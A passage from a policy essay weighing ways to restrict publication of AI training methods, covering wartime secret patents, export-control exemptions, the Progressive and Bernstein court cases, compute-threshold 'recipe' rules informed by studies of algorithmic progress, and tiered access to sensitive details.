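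Gross got round the problem by using the date the orders ended. The government cancelled nearly all of them on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from the spring of 1945 stayed secret for a few months. He compared secret patents with public ones in the same class and filing year, then checked whether the difference depended on how long the secrecy could have lasted. If secrecy itself did the damage, the effect should have been largest for the early inventions.

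Among firms without contracts from the wartime research office, a secret patent filed in 1945 was nearly 15 percent more likely to receive any later citation than one filed in 1940. The shortfall in citations to the earlier patents appeared mainly in patents filed three or four years after the original and then faded. Gross infers that a generation of follow-on inventions was lost but that inventors did not permanently forget the secret work. He found no such effect for firms with research contracts, which could get permission to share secret inventions with one another.

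Firms also changed what they worked on. Gross estimates that a firm with half of its wartime patent applications in a field made secret became about 14 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in the five years after the war, compared with a firm that had almost none made secret. The drop was about 33 points for firms with few earlier patents, while large firms showed no clear effect. Some firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents, though Gross thinks large firms would then have reacted more strongly than small ones.

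Secrecy also delayed products. Gross searched the catalogues of Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patent titles. About a tenth of the terms from patents that officials had never evaluated for secrecy appeared there. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared.

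To test whether the orders kept the inventions secret, Gross tracked 1,143 words that first appeared in patent titles during the war, nearly 100 of them in secret patents. He counted how often each word appeared in the text of other patents and in Google's collection of scanned books. Until 1945, the words from secret patents did not become more common relative to the other words. Then their use jumped in both collections.

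That is good evidence that the secret inventions stayed out of print, but it doesn't show what foreign governments knew. Google Books doesn't include spies' reports, and a German engineer who invented the same circuit wouldn't have used the American inventor's new word for it. Wartime censorship and ordinary classification also kept information secret. Gross therefore measured the harm to American inventors much better than the delay to rivals.

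I expect a six-month hold on AI papers would do less harm than an order that lasted up to five years, but it might well harm similar people. A large laboratory with government contracts and permission to share secret methods would lose little. A start-up or university group without that permission would lose access to other people's methods and might also have to stop using its own.

### Why export controls miss published papers

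The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of most civilian technology with possible military uses. Under its rules, explaining a controlled technology to a foreign citizen in the United States can count as an export, so in principle the rules could cover a professor discussing training methods with a foreign student.

In practice, two exemptions free ordinary academic work from the need for a licence. The first covers published information, apart from some encryption code, according to the bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) extends this to sending a manuscript to other researchers or to the organisers of an open conference so that they can consider it for publication. The second, in a section of the rules titled *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, covers research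 whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as long as the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons.

Together, the exemptions mean the protein group needs no licence to discuss the optimizer with a foreign student during the experiments, submit the paper to a conference or post it online.

A company that keeps the same optimizer secret loses the research exemption, but it needs a licence only if the method is on the control list or is going to a forbidden user or destination. General training methods aren't on the list. If BIS added them, a company would need a licence to send its method to one laboratory in Beijing, but the exemptions would still let it publish the method worldwide without one.

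The exemptions could also penalise researchers who agree to an embargo. BIS exempts research only when the researchers are free to publish it, and restores the exemption when a restriction ends. If training methods were on the list, a university that accepted a six-month delay might have to keep some foreign students away from the work during that time. BIS makes an allowance for researchers who volunteer for government review and follow its outcome, but not for those who promise a company or journal that they will wait. A law that creates an embargo should therefore preserve the exemption while the embargo lasts.

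The United States has come closest to controlling AI models themselves with a rule that BIS published on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Besides tightening controls on chips, it required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that weights freely available to the public were exempt. This followed the same logic as the exemption for published papers. The rule covered the weights rather than the methods used to produce them.

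The US rule on artificial intelligence diffusion never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the bureau also promised to rescind the rule formally and replace it. Later American controls have mostly concerned chips and the people who use them, and none appears to require a licence for general training methods.

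Removing the exemptions for AI would turn export controls into restrictions on publication. The government has done this once before, for encryption code, and a person who wrote some of that code sued it.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech and of the press, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which blocks speech before it is published. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two justices wrote that the government would have to show publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

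Eight years later, a judge decided that a magazine article met that test. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates, and in February 1979 his editors at *The Progressive* sent a draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

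In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin barred publication of the technical parts of Morland's article while the case continued. Judge Robert Warren accepted that nobody could use the article to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, since that takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country build one sooner by sparing it "blind alleys". He gave the example of French physicists in the 1930s who left a basic feature of the chain reaction out of their equation, an error nobody noticed for about a year.

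People who want to withhold AI papers make a similar argument, since a paper on a training method also helps its readers avoid failed experiments.

The magazine replied that Morland had used public sources. Warren found that some of the facts were public, but that no public source correctly described the American design. He also found that it took skill to recognize which facts mattered and put them together. He ruled that the Atomic Energy Act was neither vague nor too broad. In his view, wrongly blocking the article would do damage to press freedom that could later be repaired, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war.

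The magazine asked the judge to lift his order, arguing that the article's three key concepts had since become public. A second ruling from the same court, also called *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), describes the motion, which he denied. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by another amateur researcher that covered much the same material, and the government dropped its case. The magazine published the article in November, according to First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

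The appeals court heard arguments but never ruled, so no higher court has decided whether Congress can make privately discovered information secret from birth. One trial judge's preliminary order is a weak precedent for an AI law. The case also suggests that litigation is a poor way to keep a secret. By suing, the government revealed that Morland had got something right, and it delayed publication of the main ideas by only about six months.

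### Bernstein's encryption code

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wrote a paper about it and two short programs. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish them, and it replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed one. After he sued, the department conceded that he could publish the paper without a licence, but it still claimed control over the code and over a set of English instructions with the same content as the code. The Commerce Department took over the rules in 1996 and kept most of them. Under its rules, Bernstein could print the code in a book but needed a licence to put it on the internet, where foreigners could read it.

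In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The government had argued that source code differs from other writing because it can make a computer do something. The majority held that programmers also write code for other people to read, as economists draw graphs, and that a practical function doesn't remove the Constitution's protection. It added that a rule requiring mathematicians to get a licence before publishing equations would clearly face the same scrutiny. A paper on an AI method consists mostly of prose, equations and test results, so it should be at least as well protected as Snuffle, Bernstein's encryption program.

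The majority then examined the licensing process, in which officials could refuse a license whenever an export might conflict with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", a standard that hardly limited them. The judges also applied safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing system. Under *Freedman*, any restraint before a court has ruled must last only for a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review it quickly, and the censor must go to court and prove its case.

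The encryption rules lacked the first two safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide, but they could refer an application to the President, who had no deadline. Internal appeals only had to finish in a "reasonable time", and nobody could challenge the final decision in court. Having found these two faults, the majority didn't decide whether the government also had to start the court case.

The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought that most people who obtain encryption code want to encrypt messages, not discuss cryptography. He saw exporting the code as closer to supplying a tool than to speaking, and would have let Bernstein challenge the export rules only as they applied to him.

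The ruling no longer binds anyone. The Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and, according to The IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew the opinion. The government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the case ended without a final decision on the old ones. In *Junger v. Daley*, also in 2000, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code but didn't decide whether the encryption rules were valid. The Supreme Court has never ruled on licensing scientific papers. In *Bernstein* the government didn't claim that publication would cause immediate harm to national security, so the case doesn't settle what happens when the government makes that claim.

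### What would help a compulsory review in court

A narrow trigger would help a restriction survive in court. Judge Warren upheld a law that names atomic weapons, and the Ninth Circuit panel rejected one that let officials invoke foreign policy. A board whose powers covered only general training methods above a stated compute-equivalent gain would be much easier to defend, because a judge could tell whether it had followed the rule.

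The deadline has to be binding, like the sixty days in Leonard Adleman's cryptography grant. A board should not be able to restart it by asking for more information or by passing the paper to a higher official. Before the deadline, the board should have to ask a judge for an order and present its evidence, in a closed hearing if necessary. A year-long restriction would then require the judge's order.

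A judge who doesn't understand optimizers can get help from a panel. Judge Warren offered to appoint five mediators with security clearances: two weapons scientists, two journalists, and a lawyer or retired judge as chair. The parties didn't agree to the proposal. A court hearing AI cases could keep a similar panel ready, replacing one of the journalists with a scientist from outside AI.

Other features would do little to help a licensing scheme survive a court challenge. The Ninth Circuit panel gave no weight to officials' assurances that they would use their discretion fairly, because authors censor themselves when they fear a refusal. An appeal to the same agency does not replace review by a court. Calling the scheme an export control would not help much either, because the panel looked at what the rules stopped Bernstein from saying.

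Even under a well-designed procedure, the government would have to prove harm. Publishing the protein group's optimizer, for example, would cause harm only if someone adopted the method, obtained chips and data, trained a more capable model and then lost control of it or misused it. Warren also accepted a fairly long chain of events, but everyone agreed on what a hydrogen bomb does. Experts disagree about whether more capable AI would be catastrophic, and if a rival would find the optimizer within six months anyway, it is hard to call the damage from publishing it irreparable. I think a court would probably reject most such orders. It would be even less likely to uphold a blanket ban, which would restrict thousands of papers without evidence about any of them.

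The government has more freedom to restrict publication by people who have agreed to let it review their work first. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing to the agency before publication. Companies and scientists who want government contracts or secret information could make similar promises. But in 1991 a federal court in Washington struck down a clause in a Stanford research contract that required the university to get government approval before publishing preliminary results on an artificial heart. The clause let officials object on vague grounds, much as the encryption rules did.

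### China and the European Union

In August 2020 China added several AI technologies to its list of restricted exports, including systems that use people's data to recommend content. This meant that ByteDance, then under American pressure to sell TikTok, would need a licence to transfer its recommendation algorithm to a foreign buyer. The rules apply to transfers abroad through trade, investment or technical cooperation, so they fit a sale much better than a freely available paper. They didn't prevent DeepSeek from publishing how it trained R1. China could extend them to papers without a constitutional barrier like the First Amendment, but there is little sign that it wants its companies to stop publishing.

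The European Union's AI Act requires disclosure to officials instead of secrecy. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and the computation used. They must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or to national authorities on request, and officials must protect any trade secrets in it. Developers of most open-source models are exempt unless their models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The public receives only a summary of the training data.

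The Act doesn't stop anyone from publishing a method, but records like these could improve a review board's decisions. If the files showed that three leading developers already used the protein group's optimizer, the board would have little reason to withhold it from biologists. At present officials may use the documents only to carry out their duties under the Act, so the Act would have to change to allow this use.

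## Restricting only the recipes for the largest training runs

A rule limited to training runs above a stated size would have a clear threshold that a court could apply. It would leave nearly all AI papers unrestricted and withhold only what a developer learns by building one of the largest models. Its value depends on how much of what rivals want to know comes from those runs rather than from small experiments that anyone can repeat.

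### What developers have already published

Two reports give unusually full accounts of large training runs. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a model that took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) covers a run less than a tenth that size.

| Part of the recipe | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Standard transformer, 405 billion parameters | Mixture of experts, 671 billion parameters, with equations |
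| Data | 15.6 trillion tokens; filters; proportions of each type | 14.8 trillion tokens; a section on how DeepSeek assembled them |
| Settings and schedule | Passages of 8,000 tokens, later 128,000; a final phase on selected text | A section on settings; longer passages in two stages, 32,000 then 128,000 |
| Hardware arrangement | Up to 16,000 H100 chips | 2,048 H800 chips; 8-bit arithmetic; a schedule that overlaps calculation and communication |
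| Later fine-tuning | Several rounds of worked examples and human preferences | Worked examples, then reinforcement learning |

Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a language model reads. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek-V3 is built this way, so it uses only 37 billion of its parameters on each token.

Some of the details are very specific. Meta's final mix of training data was about 50 percent general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent text in other languages. Meta deleted any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. To spread tokens evenly across its model's experts, DeepSeek added a small number to each expert's score when choosing where to send a token. After every training step it lowered that number for experts that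 had received too many tokens and raised it for those that had received too few. An engineer can use either trick after reading one paragraph. Scher remarks that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge, which makes them hard to secure.

Neither company released its training text. DeepSeek's $5.576 million cost figure covers only the official run, not its earlier research and experiments, so readers got a working recipe without most of the record of failed attempts.

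The leading closed companies already withhold most of this, so a recipe rule, like an embargo, would mainly affect developers that still publish.

### Three possible triggers

Lawmakers could define a restricted recipe in three ways:

- *Experiment compute.* Authors add up the computation in all their paper's experiments, and the rule applies above a threshold such as 10^22 FLOP.
- *Demonstrated scale.* The rule covers evidence that a method works, or fails, in a model trained with more than, say, 10^24 FLOP. Anyone may still publish the method itself.
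- *Type of detail.* The rule lists items such as data proportions, settings and the division of work across chips, and authors leave them out.

The protein group's optimizer paper reports only small experiments, so the group could publish it under a rule that applied only above a certain level of experiment compute or demonstrated scale. If the rule instead restricted a list of details at any scale, the group would have to remove its settings from the paper, and other biologists would struggle to reproduce the results.

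### What it took to invent 36 methods

Experiment compute is the easiest trigger to measure, but researchers have invented many important methods with very little of it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 methods that Meta and DeepSeek used in *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. He went through the reports on Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors, and found the paper that introduced each method. He then estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models for each paper, including those trained only to test one component. Some authors gave him the figures directly. He also recorded how many operations per second their hardware could perform.

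About half of the 36 methods, the share that Scher cites, took no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. About half needed no more hardware than eight H100 chips. Nine took a negligible amount of computation. Most of those nine do the same arithmetic more efficiently or split it across chips, so their inventors could check them with a few steps of training instead of a whole run. But these checks often needed many chips, and five of the nine methods used more hardware than eight H100s.

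The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. The experiments for FlashAttention, a 2022 method that speeds up transformers by moving less data in and out of a chip's memory, took 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP. A threshold of 10^22 FLOP would have missed both, since the transformer experiments used 250 times less compute than that and the FlashAttention experiments 16 times less. It would have missed 24 of the 36 methods in all.

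Developing new methods is taking more and more computation. Leaving out the nine methods that took negligible computation, Barnett found that the FLOP used to develop a new method grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14. Chips' performance per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers must also have been using more expensive hardware. As a result, a fixed threshold of 10^22 FLOP covers a very different share of his catalogue in each period.

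| Date of method | Methods in the catalogue | Took 10^22 FLOP or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2021 | 15 | 1 |
| 2022–2023 | 13 | 4 |
| 2024 | 8 | 7 |

The 2024 figures probably exaggerate the change. Meta and DeepSeek developed at least six of those eight methods, and a company with thousands of chips may run large experiments simply because it can. If the trends continue, though, the median new method in 2028 will require about 10^24 FLOP (again excluding methods that use negligible computation) and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s.

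Barnett acknowledges several limits to his figures. Papers leave out most failed experiments, so the researchers used more computation than he counted, although they might have needed less if they had been more careful. He didn't count later papers that tested a method at larger scale, or the earlier research it built on. The catalogue excludes closed models and all *post-training*, the fine-tuning that follows pre-training. Some papers include too little detail about their hardware for an estimate. Developers also tend to cite their own work, and DeepSeek had developed five of the 17 methods he listed for DeepSeek-V3. Researchers with less computation would probably run smaller experiments, stop failing ones sooner and look for different kinds of methods.

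He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His figures count equally against a publication rule based on experiment compute.

### Gains that grow with scale

A method that takes few resources to invent may still be very useful in a large training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* investigated the sources of the estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. In experiments called ablations, the researchers took a small modern transformer, swapped one component at a time for an older one, and measured how much more computation the altered model needed to match the original's performance.

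Most of the gains were modest. A newer way of encoding word order was 1.44 times as efficient as the original, and the standard optimizer, AdamW, was 1.67 times as efficient as a simpler one. The schedule for changing the learning rate (how far each training step adjusts the model) made less than 5 percent difference. Together, all the tested improvements increased efficiency by less than a factor of 10. With published estimates for untested methods, such as better data, the total gain was still less than a factor of 100.

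The paper's explanation is *scale dependence*. A method is scale-independent if it saves the same proportion of computation in every run, and scale-dependent if that proportion changes with the size of the run. For a scale-dependent method, the compute-equivalent gain is a function, f(C). If training with the old method takes C FLOP, the new method reaches the same performance with C/f(C).

The largest example is the switch from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM, or long short-term memory network, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary, whereas a transformer can compare the tokens in a passage directly. The authors trained both kinds of network at many sizes and measured their *loss*, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. They fitted a curve to each:

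loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α).

Here 1.9 is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, and A is a constant. The exponent α was 0.093 for transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs, so transformers improve faster as computation grows. Setting the two losses equal shows that the transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. With a hundred times more computation, the advantage is about 3.6 times larger. It was a factor of about 8 in small runs and, by extrapolation, 77 at the compute levels of 2017. The older estimate of 7.2 for the transformer is much lower partly because it rests on the assumption that the gain is the same at every scale.

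The other example corrected a mistake about how to divide computation between model size and training data. Training a transformer takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so a developer with more computation can build a larger model, use more text, or both. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *scaling laws*, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, its data and the computation used. Kaplan's group recommended using most of any increase in computation to make the model larger. Under their formula, a hundred times more computation means a model about 29 times larger, trained on only 3.5 times more data. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow about equally, or tenfold each in this example. They trained a model this way and called it Chinchilla. Later researchers traced Kaplan's error to small test models,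 parameters left out of the count, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of each run.

According to *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from the research organisation Forethought, the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules perform about equally well at 10^20 FLOP. Switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's cuts the computation needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* takes as the typical budget for a notable model in 2023. Using Kaplan's rule would therefore waste most of a large developer's computation but almost none of a small university group's.

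At the 2023 budget, the paper reconstructs a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and scale-independent methods about 2.6. Because these factors multiply, the paper compares their logarithms. By that measure, the first two changes, which depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the total.

These estimates extrapolate a long way from small transformers, which had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The largest took around 10^17 FLOP to train, tens of thousands of times less than the 2023 budget. If the true difference between the two exponents is a quarter smaller or larger than measured, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, though the two changes still account for most of it across that range. The paper may also understate how much gains depend on scale. It treats mixture of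 experts as a constant gain of 2, but Forethought cites one study that estimates a gain of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates 20 at 10^20 FLOP, with both gains growing with scale.

### Cheap ideas and expensive tests

Barnett's figures suggest that limiting computation hardly slows research, while the scaling experiments suggest that it slows research a lot. Both can be true, because Barnett counted only the computation used to find an idea and left out the computation needed to learn whether it works in a large run.

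Tests on small models can understate or overstate how much a method helps a large one. Comparing a small transformer with a small LSTM shows only part of the advantage transformers have at larger sizes, and some methods might look harmful until someone tries them in a large model. Other methods look good only in small models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta tried a final phase of training on practice material for two mathematics tests. This improved the 8-billion-parameter model's performance by 24.0 percent on one test and 6.4 percent on the other, but made a negligible difference to the 405-billion-parameter model. Because Meta published this result, a rival can skip the experiment.

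The history of 8-bit arithmetic shows how the compute used to test an idea rises. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, but rounding errors can ruin a training run. By Barnett's estimates, Noune and colleagues tested 8-bit formats in 2022 with 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP, and Peng and colleagues trained language models with them in 2023 using 1.1 × 10^23. DeepSeek then used 8-bit arithmetic for a run of about 3 × 10^24 and called it the first validation on an extremely large model. The idea was more than two years old by then, but DeepSeek's rivals learned from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* that they could safely use it in a very large run, and how DeepSeek had kept the errors under control.

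DeepSeek's figures also give a rough price for finding out such things independently. Its main pre-training stage took 2.664 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $2 each, or about $5.3 million in total.

| Size of one test | Cost | Time on 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | $18,000 | 4 hours |
| 10^23 FLOP | $180,000 | 2 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.8 million | 18 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | $18 million | 6 months |

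Suppose a rival knows of 20 promising ideas but not which ones work at scale. If a test of 10^23 FLOP is enough to find out, the rival can test all 20 in about five weeks for $3.6 million, a trivial sum for a large AI company. If each test takes 10^24 FLOP, testing all 20 costs $36 million and occupies its cluster for about a year. A rival with more chips would finish sooner but pay the same amount. It could save money by testing several ideas in one run, or by trying them in a model it already planned to train.

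Withholding large-scale results delays a well-funded rival by weeks if medium-sized tests reliably show whether a method works, and by months if only a run near the frontier can show it. It would not have delayed rivals' adoption of the transformer by much, because the transformer's advantage was already large at 2017 compute levels. It works better for findings like the Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and training data, which makes no difference in small models.

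Forethought concludes from scale dependence that restrictions on research become less necessary if governments cap the size of training runs, because algorithms improve more slowly when computation doesn't grow. If training runs keep growing, it argues, larger runs make good methods more obvious, so restrictions become less effective. For example, even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM today. Forethought applies this second point to *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan, in which training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while algorithmic progress slows.

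A recipe rule is probably most useful while a few companies can afford frontier-scale training runs and their rivals can't. Once the rivals can, they will learn much of the withheld information by doing their own runs.

### Choosing among the triggers

Experiment compute is a poor trigger even apart from the methods it misses. It restricts everything in a paper whose experiments used a lot of compute, including any general ideas that readers could use at small scale. Authors could also avoid the restriction by splitting one project into several papers.

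A rule based on the scale at which an algorithm has been shown to work fits the evidence better. The transformer and FlashAttention papers could still be published, and so could the protein group's optimizer. If a large company later found that the optimizer also worked in a run of 10^25 FLOP, it would have to keep that finding secret. Biologists would lose very little, since none of them plans a run that large, and rival companies would have to pay for their own test.

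Companies also reveal outside their papers which methods held up at scale, as OpenAI did when it announced o1. Regulators would have to extend the rule to announcements or accept that rivals will learn which methods held up, but not how the developer made them work. Releasing a model's weights also reveals its architecture, because people need to know it to run the model.

The details would still be worth withholding, because a method can appear to fail with the wrong settings. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports that scaling a transformer trained with SGD, a simple optimizer, proved almost impossible when processing more than 128 passages at a time. Researchers had long thought SGD inherently worse than the Adam family of optimizers, until a 2025 study found only a very small difference with the right settings. A rival that knows a competitor's method but not its settings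 could try the method, see it fail and wrongly give up on it.

The list of details should include data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with every combination of model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had made training 12.0 times as efficient, while better model recipes had made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from data quality. Meta credits Llama 3's improvement mainly to better data and larger scale, with little change to the architecture. A ban that covered only algorithms would still let developers publish how they improved their data.

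Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models matters less, because they think its main contribution was to make very large runs possible by preventing the instabilities and memory shortages that stop them. They also suspect that careful filtering helps small models more than large ones, which have the capacity to learn from almost any text. Both points are reasons to tie the list of details to the size of the run.

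The best version of the rule would apply only to training runs above a set size and would list the details to be withheld. For those runs, the developer would withhold the data proportions and filters, the training settings, the hardware arrangement and the results showing which methods helped or failed. It could still publish the general design, the total computation, the test scores and the safety evaluations. It could also describe new methods if it supported them with smaller experiments.

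Officials could also enforce a restriction on recipes more easily than one on ideas. Scher considers clusters of about eight H100s effectively undetectable, so nobody could reliably find the experiments behind half of Barnett's catalogue. Testing an idea at scale is much easier to detect because it takes more hardware. Scher suggests that inspectors check training code on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods, because people who do secret research on a small cluster will want a large one to exploit what they find. The same inspectors would know which organisations had recipes to withhold.

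### Ageing thresholds, cheap fine-tuning and combined results

A fixed threshold becomes too low as the largest runs grow, because the rule restricts more and more work that is no longer at the frontier. It also becomes too high as efficiency improves, because a developer could eventually train a model as capable as one the rule covers today using a run below the threshold, and publish the full recipe. Caps on training runs have this second problem too.

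Which problem matters more depends on what the threshold is for. If the aim is to preserve the leaders' advantage, regulators could set it at a hundredth of the largest known run. Forethought puts today's largest runs at about 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would start at about 10^24 and rise as they grew. Under a treaty that capped training runs, the largest runs would stop growing, and the threshold should fall as methods improved, though perhaps not quickly. For training runs of around 10^16 FLOP, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that algorithms became only about 20 times more efficient over the period it studied. Moore's law, the historical trend in chip performance, gives a factor of 32 over ten years.

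Post-training is a more serious gap. It took 5,000 of DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 0.2 percent. That is around 6 × 10^21 FLOP if the chips worked at the same rate as in pre-training, so a threshold of 10^24 FLOP that counted only post-training would not cover it. The rule should also count the computation used to train the underlying model, which would put DeepSeek-R1, built on V3, above the threshold.

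But the rule would also cover a student's project that fine-tuned a downloaded copy of Llama 3 to study bias. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the rule only to the organisation that trained the underlying model. An outsider who discovered a better form of reinforcement learning on an open model would then be free to publish it. That would be a real loss of coverage, since Patel and Han attribute many of the last two years' gains to reinforcement learning. Forethought suspects that these gains also depend on scale, because a model must already be able to solve some problems before training can reward it for solving them, but it finds no conclusive evidence. Barnett notes that post-training may not stay cheap as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

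One argument for a blanket ban is that rivals can combine small published results. The ablations suggest that this is difficult, because separate gains don't simply multiply. Four changes made to the transformer since 2017 would give a 3.55-fold gain if their separate gains multiplied, but together they gave only a 1.33-fold gain. For all the changes from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the multiplied gain is 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. Someone has to test combinations to learn which ones work, and that knowledge is much of what a recipe contains.

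However, small experiments can sometimes replace a large one. Meta chose Llama 3's data mix by training several small models on each candidate mix, predicting how a large model would perform, and then training a larger model to check. When such predictions are reliable, withholding the large-scale result does little to delay rivals. Kaplan's error shows that they aren't always reliable, and a rival can't be sure whether its prediction is right until somebody runs the large test.

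### Which sciences the rule would affect

Most adjacent science would be unaffected. A statistician proving a theorem about optimizers, a neuroscientist comparing a small network with a brain and a biologist training a modest protein model all use far less than 10^24 FLOP. They could also still read the kind of recipe they need. Patel and Han, for example, relied on settings for a series of small models that Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, had published as part of its OLMo 2 recipe.

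A few large scientific models would exceed the compute threshold. ESM3, a protein model released in 2024, took about 10^24 FLOP to train. An exemption for specific applications, like the one in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, could cover the biological results and data, but would less easily cover the training methods.

The rule would also affect people who study the largest models from outside. Researchers who look for bias or copyrighted work in training data, or check whether a model had already seen the questions in a test, need to know what data the developer used. Meta says it kept the training sets of common tests out of the text for Llama 3's final phase, but outsiders can't confirm this without the data. Chip designers would lose reports like DeepSeek's, which includes suggestions for future hardware. AI safety researchers would find it harder to trace a large model's behaviour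 back to its training.

This restriction would hinder research on scaling laws most, because that research studies what changes as models grow. Both entries on scaling laws in Barnett's catalogue used more than 10^22 FLOP, with the Chinchilla work at about 10^23. A threshold of 10^24 FLOP would leave experiments of that size unrestricted, but it would withhold the recipes for the larger runs that test their predictions.

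Outsiders have done much to correct research on scaling laws. Independent researchers explained why Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results disagreed. Others reanalysed Hoffmann's data and estimated that the loss no model can remove is 1.8, not the published 1.69. They could do this because the companies had published their formulas and enough of their results to check. Under a recipe rule, a mistake like Kaplan's in a frontier company's scaling law could last until the company noticed it, unless some outside researchers could see the figures.

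## Giving sensitive details only to vetted readers

Tiered access would let some outsiders check a company's scaling law, or use its optimizer, without making either public. Unlike an embargo, which makes all readers wait equally long, it gives some readers access immediately and excludes the rest for as long as the restriction lasts.

### Splitting up the optimizer paper

The protein group could divide its optimizer paper like this:

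| Part of the result | Who gets it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The claim, the test scores and a report by a second team that repeated the experiments | Everyone | Published paper |
| The update rule (the optimizer's formula), the settings and the failed experiments | Approved researchers | Documents, under a signed agreement |
| The code and trained models | Approved researchers | On controlled premises or through an interface |

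The public part still gives rivals a hint, as OpenAI's announcement of o1 did. The group could weaken the hint by saying that it trained its protein models with half the usual computation, without mentioning that the saving came from the optimizer.

To get the update rule, a biologist applies to whoever holds it. The holder shouldn't be the protein group, since some applicants will be the group's competitors. The holder checks who she is, who employs her, what she plans to do and whether her computers are secure. She then signs terms that might let her train biological models with the optimizer and publish what she learns about proteins, but forbid her to describe the rule, use it on general models or share it with anyone except two named colleagues.

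The holder of the sensitive details logs every document a vetted reader opens. It can also give each reader a slightly different copy, for instance by changing the last digit of a setting that hardly matters, so that it can trace a leaked copy to the person who leaked it. If a reader breaks the terms, the holder closes their account and tells their employer.

If a vetted biologist learns the rule behind an optimizer, closing her account doesn't make her forget it. The US Census Bureau lets approved economists study confidential records in secure rooms, and its staff check their results before anything leaves. This works because nobody can memorise millions of records, but an optimizer's rule may be short enough to fit on an index card. Once the biologist has read it, a secure room protects only the code, and she could still use the rule if she later joined an AI company.

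### Lending the tool instead of the instructions

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) proposed that developers let people use a trained model without giving them the file, so that they can't copy it. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. It kept the model on its own computers, approved the developers who wanted to build on it, monitored how they used it and could cut off their access. Structured access also needs controls that stop users from rebuilding the model, such as a limit on how many questions they may ask it.

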